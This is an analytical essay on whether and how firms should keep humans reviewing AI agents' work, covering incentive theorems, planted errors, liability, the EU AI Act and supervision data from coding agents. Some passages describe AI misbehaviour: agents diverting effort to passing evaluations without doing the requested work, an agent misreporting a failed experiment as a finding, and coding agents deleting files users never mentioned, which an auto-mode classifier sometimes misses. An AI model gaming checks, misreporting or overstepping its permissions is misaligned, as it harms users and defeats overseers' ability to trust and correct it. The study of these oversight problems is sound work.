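*READY or Not* cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI improved results where people alone were better, but adding people made results worse where the AI alone was better. As agents overtake people on more tasks, the second case becomes the usual one. But the experiments compared average performance, so they provide little evidence on whether people were preventing an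 occasional very expensive error. They also came out before mid-2023 and used much weaker AI than firms use now.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examined why combining human and AI judgement disappoints. It found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and that they put in less effort when the AI was confident. So people can overrule a correct AI and check too little in the same experiment. The best policy in the study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Under that policy, showing people the AI's predictions on the remaining cases added almost nothing.

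### Paying for attention

Even a reviewer with perfect information may choose not to look. In the model that Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use, a person either accepts an AI's answer or works the problem out, which takes effort. A rational person accepts the answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

If a correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $8, and solving the problem themselves takes effort worth $1, a person will accept answers from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are.

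Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. Some earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. Others earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they got it right without the AI. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure, people relied less on bad advice and their results improved. When it applied to every image, some people sacrificed accuracy to earn the bonus.

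Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a harsher version of the problem in 2025, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm hires someone to check an AI's work but cannot see how carefully they check, so it pays according to whether the finished work is right. If the AI seldom errs, the finished work is nearly always right, and a reviewer can approve everything for almost full pay. To prevent this, the firm has to raise the pay in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm might instead delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even where a person and an AI would do best together.

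#### The theorems

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. A worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and corrects an AI error with probability q(e), the catch rate. The finished output is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the worker is risk-neutral and pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, expected pay per task must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the firm wants.

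Suppose that q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the firm wants an effort of 0.6, which catches 60% of errors. It pays R for each correct output. The worker's expected gain is

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate R × p, where R is the payment for a correct output and p is the AI's error rate, because effort only changes the result when the AI was wrong. It raises the reviewer's cost at the rate e, the current level of effort. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, so to get an effort of 0.6 the firm needs R = 0.6/p. That is 12 at an error rate of 5% and 600 at 0.1%, although the effort costs the reviewer 0.18 in both cases. Full effort costs half a unit, so if that is $20 per task, one unit is $40, and at the 0.1% error rate the firm would pay $24,000 for every correct output.

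No firm would do this, and other pay rules are cheaper. But Yin and colleagues also prove that under any rule based only on whether outputs are correct, pay must grow without limit as p approaches zero. Such rules include bonuses for a good overall record, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. The minimum pay they prove is much lower than the straight-line reward, though. For a risk-neutral worker it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it slightly more than doubles as p falls from 5% to 0.1%, while the straight-line reward grows fiftyfold.

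The proof also requires a single pay rule to keep the worker trying at every possible error rate. A firm that knows its agent's error rate can design a rule for that rate. At 0.1%, it could offer a bonus of about 895 for a batch of 1,000 outputs with no errors, and nothing otherwise. The worker would again choose an effort of 0.6, and the firm would pay about 0.6 per task instead of 600. But the firm would have to check that all 1,000 outputs were right, which is what it hired the worker to do. And a worker who tried exactly as hard as the firm wanted would still get nothing about a third of the time.

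The theorems also assume that pay can't go below zero. The gap between a reviewer's pay after a correct output and their pay after a missed error is what motivates them, and a penalty can create that gap at lower cost than a reward. With a penalty of 600 for each missed error, at an error rate of 0.1%, a wage of about 0.42 per task would cover both the reviewer's effort and their expected penalties. Dismissal and legal liability work like this, which gives firms another reason to have a named person sign off critical code. In dollars, however, the engineer would earn about $17 a review and owe $24,000 for each missed bug, and few people would accept those terms.

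Paying reviewers more for catching rare errors may not be enough to stop them from overlooking those errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets carried a larger reward, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

#### Choosing a worse AI

The idea that a firm might prefer a less reliable AI predates the contracting paradox. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider a firm that can give a decision to an AI, whose choices fit the firm's aims better, or to a person, who must put in effort to learn which choice is best. A person who expects the AI to decide has little reason to make that effort. They show that a firm that wants this effort is more likely to let the person decide, to invest less in the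 AI's reliability, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

This can make sense when the difference in reliability is small. If an agent makes errors in 4% of tasks and its reviewer catches 60% of them, errors remain in 1.6% of tasks, which is slightly better than an unreviewed agent with a 2% error rate. But an unreviewed agent with a 1% error rate beats both and saves the cost of the reviews. With a gap that large, a firm would need another reason to keep the weaker agent, such as a reviewer who catches a costly kind of error that the stronger one still makes. Knowledge at Wharton also suggests choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look, which seems a better way to keep them engaged.

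### Planted errors

The theorems don't apply if a firm pays reviewers for catches instead of correct outputs. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the firm pays 600 for each real error that a reviewer corrects. The reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.6, and because catches are rare, the firm pays only 0.36 per task on average. Someone must confirm that the errors were real, or reviewers will report imaginary ones. A larger problem is that a reviewer who reads 1,000 changes a month would catch nothing in more than half of months, and the firm couldn't tell whether the reviewer had been diligent or idle.

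Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant known errors in the work reviewers check, to measure and reward their attention. Suppose a firm plants errors in 2% of tasks and pays 30 for each one caught. Expected pay then rises with effort at a rate of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.6. The agent's own error rate doesn't affect this incentive, so the incentive doesn't weaken as the agent improves. The bonuses cost an average of 0.36 per task, plus the cost of making the planted errors. A firm can make them by altering the AI's output or by reusing real mistakes that someone has already corrected.

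Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but with simulated workers, so the tests can't show how real reviewers would respond. Airports already use something similar routinely. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) that many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake guns and explosives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

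Planted errors also let a firm measure the catch rate, d. With 20 planted errors among 1,000 changes a month, it would know d to within about six percentage points after a year. A low count of reported mistakes would then be easier to interpret.

Planting errors to keep reviewers alert doesn't justify a check that costs more than it saves even when the reviewer is alert. At an error rate of 0.1% and a cost of $2,000 per error, an engineer who catches 60% of errors prevents an average loss of $1.20 per $20 check. Planted errors are worth much more where an error costs $200,000, because the same check then prevents an average loss of $120 if the engineer catches 60% of errors, but only $20 if they catch 10%.

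#### Recognising the plants

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. An engineer might notice that a faulty line doesn't look like the agent's usual code, or that the same bug has appeared before. In the model, a reviewer's effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary task contains a planted error. If they estimate this at 80% of the true rate, effort in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.48. If they can always pick out the planted errors before checking anything, they have no reason to check the rest. Yin and colleagues think this is less of a worry when most of the work is finding the error, as in proofreading, because a reviewer has to read carefully to recognise a planted one.

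#### Learning only what the firm plants

Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the displays, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one. The students found more of the Ts in the original displays, and their false alarms stayed rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

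The next experiment had people look for two letters, T and O. When researchers planted only one of the letters, people found more of the real targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, since people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often and didn't examine more of the display overall. So planting date-format errors may make a firm's engineers very good at finding those errors but no better at finding others, and the firm can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

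The number of planted errors also matters. Becker and colleagues planted targets in one display in six, and concluded that this worked by making targets seem more common. Planting errors in 2% of tasks may provide enough incentive, but people in laboratories still miss many targets at that rate. Planting more takes up more of the engineer's day, and before the code goes live the firm has to remove any that the engineer misses. A second reader is another option, but doubles the reading time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, from 2016, found that inserting known cases into mammogram screening did no better than having two people read each mammogram.

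### One operator instead of two

Firms can sometimes observe attention directly. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that a mobile phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip, and that the operator looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

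Uber originally put two people in each test car but cut this to one some months before the crash. Cameras recorded what operators were doing, but the NTSB said that Uber rarely checked the recordings and that removing the second operator made this weak supervision worse. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works.

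The contracting paradox and the low-prevalence effect do not fully explain the crash. The software handled people crossing outside a crosswalk badly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. A second operator might not have seen Herzberg in time. But a second operator costs a full wage for every hour on the road, and almost all of those hours are uneventful, so a firm that removes one sees the saving in its accounts long before the loss. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it returned to two people in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time.

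## Whose losses the decision counts

The running example treats the full $2,000 cost of an uncaught error as the firm's own loss, but some of it often falls on other people. If a faulty change exposes customers' card numbers, the firm pays for the repair, and the customers spend their evenings cancelling cards. Let s now stand for the share of the loss that the firm bears. Its break-even error rate becomes

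p* = c / (d × s × L)

If a check costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, a firm that bears a quarter of the loss stops reviewing once the error rate drops below 6.7%. Review is still worthwhile for society until the rate falls to 1.7%, because others bear the rest of the loss. Between those two rates, the firm skips checks that would save society more than they cost.

Suppose the agent gets 4% of tasks wrong. Each check prevents an average loss of $48, but the firm would have borne only $12 of that. If the firm drops review, it gains $8 a task and everyone else loses $36.

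This gap may close on its own as agents improve. If the agent's error rate halves every year, it falls from 6.7% to 1.7% in two years, and then dropping review makes sense for everybody. But s, the firm's share of the loss, is probably smaller for large losses, because a firm can't lose more than it owns and contracts often cap what it owes its customers. If a $200,000 error falls entirely on a customer whose contract caps damages at $20,000, the firm's break-even rate is 0.17% and society's is 0.017%. At the same pace, the error rate would take more than three years to fall from the first to the second.

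A firm can also review too much. When an error drives a customer to a competitor, the competitor gains the profit the firm loses, so the firm's loss can exceed society's. If an error costs society $2,000 but costs the firm $4,000, the firm keeps reviewing until the error rate falls to 0.8%.

### The worker's own calculation

Even a firm that bears the full loss relies on workers who bear only part of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and pass on the result unchecked. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The worker bears the full burden of their own effort, while the institution bears only part of that burden and has more at stake in the result.

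In their illustrative example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Getting a task right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss. If a task takes the worker 3 units of effort, handing it to the AI unchecked saves the worker those 3 units and loses them 1.4 in expected results (a tenth of 14). The institution gains 0.9 (30% of 3) and loses 2.6 (a tenth of 26). A sensible worker therefore delegates, although the institution would be better off if they did the task themselves.

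The worker and the institution also disagree about checking. Catching an error and redoing the task is worth 7.5 units to this worker, after the effort of redoing it, and 18.6 to the institution. Huang and colleagues rate workers' skill at checking on a scale from 0 to 1. On their numbers, this worker doesn't check at all if their skill is below 0.19, but once the AI has the task, the institution would want anyone above about 0.02 to do some checking.

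The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the worker's best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI can therefore abruptly change how much a worker delegates. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, workers for whom the task takes between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort switch from doing it by hand to delegating it. Among them, those who are bad at checking then deliver work that is 70% correct, down from 75%, which leaves the institution worse off with the better AI.

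That particular problem goes away when the AI becomes more accurate than the worker. The disagreement about checking doesn't. With an AI that is right 95% of the time in the same example, the worker never checks, however skilled they are, while the institution still wants checking from anyone whose skill is above 0.16. So workers may stop looking well before the firm would choose to end review. (This assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker. A doctor who could lose their licence over one mistake may want to check more than the hospital does.)

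Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 45% of cases when working alone and in 39% with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone got every finding right in 37% of cases. Based on the fitted model, the clinician caught an estimated 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 45% and 39% is two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

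They find that a larger reward for success helps with some workers but not others. When a firm can observe the checking, for example by planting errors, rewarding it directly makes more workers check.

### Unverified work across the economy

Catalini and colleagues apply a similar argument to the whole economy. In their model, automating a task gets ever cheaper, while the cost of verifying it is

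wage × feedback time / experience

where feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and experience is the skill that the checker has built up. A failed test shows up in seconds, but a bad investment strategy might take years to reveal itself. Experience builds up slowly, because people have to spend time acquiring it.

Firms verify a task only if checking it costs less than a fixed budget. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call this the runaway risk zone. A firm still uses agents for these tasks because its own expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking. The firm with a 4% error rate is in the same position, but this now applies to a growing share of all work.

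They write the resulting cost to others as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × A

where A is the amount of work agents do, v is the share of it that people verify, and τ (between 0 and 1) measures how closely the agents' work matches what people wanted. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 40% of it and τ is 0.9, then X is 60. If the work grows to 10,000 units and people can verify only 10% of it, X is 900. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty output passes its tests and counts as production until the harm appears.

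This is a theoretical model. Catalini and colleagues treat the growth of computing, the level of wages and the verification budget as given, and the widening gap between what agents do and what people can check follows largely from those assumptions. They also assume that τ falls as the gap widens, unless people put enough effort into keeping agents aligned. If agents become more reliable instead, X can shrink while unverified work grows. In the second case, for example, X is 45 when τ is 0.995, lower than where it started. The result therefore depends on whether agents improve faster than unverified work accumulates.

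The formula also has no equivalent of s, so it counts a loss the same way whether the firm or a stranger bears it. One of their precedents is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes. But the risk built up on Zillow's own balance sheet, so the company had a strong reason to check.

### Whether firms verify too little

Firms may buy too little verification if some of the benefit goes to others, but *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that they may also buy too much. In its model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without building the software the firm wanted. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the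 unauthorised task less rewarding for the agent.

An owner who buys more verification expects the agent to do more useful work at today's wages. But if every owner does the same, all firms want more employees to work alongside their AI, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages rise. The higher wages aren't themselves a loss to society, since workers receive them, but they make useful AI work less profitable. Because the agents partly pursue profit, they shift some capacity back to the unauthorised task. Each owner therefore gets a smaller improvement than it paid for. If wages are the only link between the firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave people better off.

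The answer can change if firms share a risk. Suppose a common event that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity across the economy. Verification at one firm then protects all the others, but the firm that pays for it ignores that benefit. Pinter finds that the benefit to other firms may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

If firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, useful output hardly changes, because better-behaved agents make up for the smaller capacity. Less capacity goes to the unauthorised task, so the common risk falls and people are better off. In this model, the case for requiring this shift is therefore fairly strong, while the case for requiring more verification alone is uncertain.

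Nobody knows how large the common risk is. As an exploratory exercise, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values for a hypothetical 10,000 software firms over a year. Their central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. But two of the 36 scenarios they supplied put that chance at about 68% and 83%. These values are guesses, and their range is wide enough to support almost any policy.

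Pinter's wage effect is a weak reason for one software firm to stop reading pull requests, since it appears only when firms across the economy change their verification together. Verification in this model works by discouraging the agent from misbehaving, so it lowers the error rate p rather than raising the catch rate d. An agent that tries to fix a bug and fails isn't diverting anything. The common risk matters more for human review because it is a case of s being less than 1. Pinter's example of agents harming another firm is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August 2026.

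### Liability and insurance

A firm that must compensate everyone its agents harm has an s of 1, and its break-even rate falls back to 1.7%. Liability for negligence can have the same effect. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. For human review, the firm is negligent if it skips a check when c is less than p × d × L, which is society's break-even condition. A firm that skips a $20 check is therefore negligent at a 4% error rate, where the check would have prevented $48 of harm on average, but not at 1%, where it would have prevented $12.

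A court would need to know the agent's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, and the firm holds most of that evidence. Victims also have to notice the harm and trace it to the agent. If only one in four does, a firm that fully compensates those victims still bears only a quarter of the loss. The company that made the agent may share the blame, and if it covers part of the damages, the firm using the agent has less reason to review the agent's work. But the maker has more reason to improve the agent, which might be the better result.

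Insurance can undo the effect of liability. If a firm is liable for all losses but an insurer pays 90% of each claim, for a premium that doesn't depend on whether anyone reviews the agent's work, the firm bears only a tenth of the loss and its break-even rate rises to about 17%. But the insurer then has almost as much reason to want review as society does. At a 4% error rate, review cuts expected claims by $43 a task, and the firm would review in return for a premium discount of just over $15 a task. The insurer could also make human review a condition of cover until the error rate falls to about 1.9%.

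To set these terms, an insurer has to estimate how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit, so that insurers can price the risk. An insurer that can't price the risk may exclude losses caused by AI. A large firm would then have a reason to review again, because it would pay for every error itself. But a single claim could exceed everything a small firm owns, in which case the exclusion would leave victims uncompensated and the firm would still have too little reason to check.

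### Duties that don't depend on the error rate

Lawmakers can also require oversight whatever it costs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, stop them, and disregard or reverse their output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Most coding agents at ordinary software firms would fall outside this category.

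These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one standard had come out by then.

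If the law requires review, nobody has to estimate L, and a firm can't escape the duty by passing its losses on to others. But the duty continues even when review is no longer worth its cost to anyone. At an error rate of 0.5%, a legally required $20 check would waste $14. A firm that reviews only because it must will also look for the cheapest check that satisfies the law, which might cost $2 and catch almost nothing.

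Article 14 mostly doesn't require such checks, because it requires that people be able to intervene but not that they approve every output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Experts from AI companies, universities and governments who met in Singapore in May 2026 preferred a sliding scale of human oversight. The resulting guidance has people make decisions at set points, according to how risky and how reversible an action is. Firms can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Relaxing the requirements avoids paying for thousands of checks that find nothing.

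However, the firm that wants to save the money usually holds the agent's record and decides when it is good enough. A firm that bears a quarter of the losses could follow this advice in good faith and relax its checks at 6.7%. A record of past errors also shows how often the agent fails, but not how much the next failure will harm other people. Singapore's government framework for AI agents partly addresses this by recommending human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions, where L is likely to be large.

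The two approaches can coexist. If an agent that screens job applicants had an excellent record, a firm following the Singapore guidance could stop having a recruiter approve each rejection. Once Article 14 applies, the system would still have to let a recruiter overrule it.

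## Agent error rates and review in practice, 2025 to 2026

According to two premises of the argument, agents' error rates should already be falling and firms should already be dropping checks that lose money. The evidence on error rates comes mostly from tests, and the evidence on review comes largely from companies that make AI or build their business on it. These companies have a reason to present less review as a success.

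### Longer tasks and fewer errors

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a well-known measure of agents' progress called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task would take an expert, usually by paying people to do it. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the expert's time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

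When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, so the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

An 80% success rate is still far from the point where review stops paying, which in the running example is about 98.3%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% anyway gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. That is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests how far apart the two kinds of progress can be. A model that finished two-hour jobs about half the time may have been reliable enough to leave unchecked only on jobs that take a person half a minute.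 (Failing a benchmark task isn't always the kind of mistake a reviewer has to catch. Sometimes the agent gives up, or the code plainly doesn't run.)

METR expects the horizon at higher reliability levels to grow about as fast as the other two. If it does, premise 1 holds for any fixed kind of work, because a task that takes an expert ten minutes becomes safer to delegate every year. But a firm's error rate also depends on the tasks it gives its agents. If the horizon doubles and the firm starts delegating tasks twice as long, the predicted failure rate stays the same.

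More recent horizons are harder to measure. In February 2026, METR estimated that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was about 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80%. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure, because the test had few very long tasks. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

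Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR also mentions a puzzling result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. If that holds generally, a firm can't assume that agents fail mostly on expensive tasks or mostly on cheap ones, so it has to estimate p separately for the tasks where L is large.

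### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent always solves half of the tasks, or that it solves every task half of the time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Review costs less when an agent's errors are predictable. Suppose two agents each get 80% of 1,000 tasks right. Agent A always fails the 200 that involve time zones and always gets the rest right, while agent B fails at random. The firm can review only the time-zone tasks for agent A, at a cost of $4,000, but has to review all 1,000 for agent B, at a cost of $20,000. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and each error costs $2,000, both policies prevent $240,000 of losses.

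To measure this property, Rabanser and colleagues ran every model in their study five times on each task. Their score for outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, scores 1, and a task that it solves half of the time scores 0. In the long run agent A would score 1 and agent B would score 0.36, despite their identical success rates.

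The scores were low for every model, including those from mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues also simulated faults such as a tool timing out, which most models handled well. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning disrupted many of them more, although the newest models did somewhat better.

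An inconsistent agent could still take little work to review if its stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. That confidence should match the agent's record, so that the agent is right on 90% of the tasks where it states 90% confidence. Recent models improved noticeably on this measure. Confidence should also be higher on the tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. If an agent is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, its confidence matches its record perfectly but can't help a reviewer choose what to read. Newer models were better at separating their successes from their failures on a test of customer-service work, but not on a test of general research tasks, where some of the latest were worse.

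In the customer-service test, agents issued refunds and changed bookings under rules such as checking a customer's identity first. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. At least in this test, then, the improvement did not leave mostly serious errors. However, another AI model judged the severity, and Rabanser and colleagues leave these scores out of their overall average because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

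The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, because earlier research had found faults, such as wrong answers in the marking key, in 24 of the original 50. Faults like these matter more as agents improve. If 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, an agent with a true error rate of 1% will seem to have a rate of about 3%, and nobody can use the benchmark to tell whether the agent's true rate is below a break-even rate of 1.7%.

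### Work that no test can mark

The tasks in these benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and developers train models heavily on such tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on the judgement tasks. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

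The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing charts, and grades the results by the standard it applies to staff. In the October 2026 round, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues stress that the score doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the criteria that models meet may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work.

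In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have found this plausible, and would have had to check the experiment's settings to discover the mistake.

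By November there were newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six it tested met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A firm relying on that index would have expected both to need about the same amount of review.

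Epoch stopped testing one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This fits premise 4, but tasks reach the threshold one at a time, and the first to do so are those whose results anyone can check at a glance.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark progress with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. Naam estimated recent models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its real internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the METR horizons are estimates, the exact multiples deserve little weight, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were far off.

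Reviewers may also find agents' remaining mistakes harder to recognise. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them difficult even to describe. As the error rate falls, reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors, even if they are just as attentive.

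### How people supervise a coding agent

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can have it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

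Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's request until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

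That is probably part of the explanation, but users can interrupt only after the agent has started to act, and only if they are watching. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

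Individuals may have changed their behaviour less than the rise in automatic approval suggests. People who don't trust the agent may give up after ten sessions, so those who reach 750 are more likely to be people who trust it. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to find the setting. Huang and colleagues' model, in which a worker's best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing, would predict that each person switches suddenly. The average could still rise gradually if people switch at different times.

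Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The argument predicts both changes, but Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled at using the product, and the figures don't show how many of the interventions they stopped making had been useful.

Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the actions had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Those estimates came from Claude, which classified each action without seeing the rest of the customer's system.

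### A classifier in place of the person

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. It responded with auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether the agent may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the system.

The agent can read and search files without the classifier's review, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project without a check, because anyone can undo the edit using the project's version history. In the break-even formula, L is so small for these actions that even a very cheap check isn't worthwhile. The classifier checks everything else, such as commands that run programs, fetch web pages or touch files outside the project.

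The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it towards a bad decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, for example by deleting something the user hadn't mentioned. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 29%. When the classifier missed, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR",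 which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the code's shared history.

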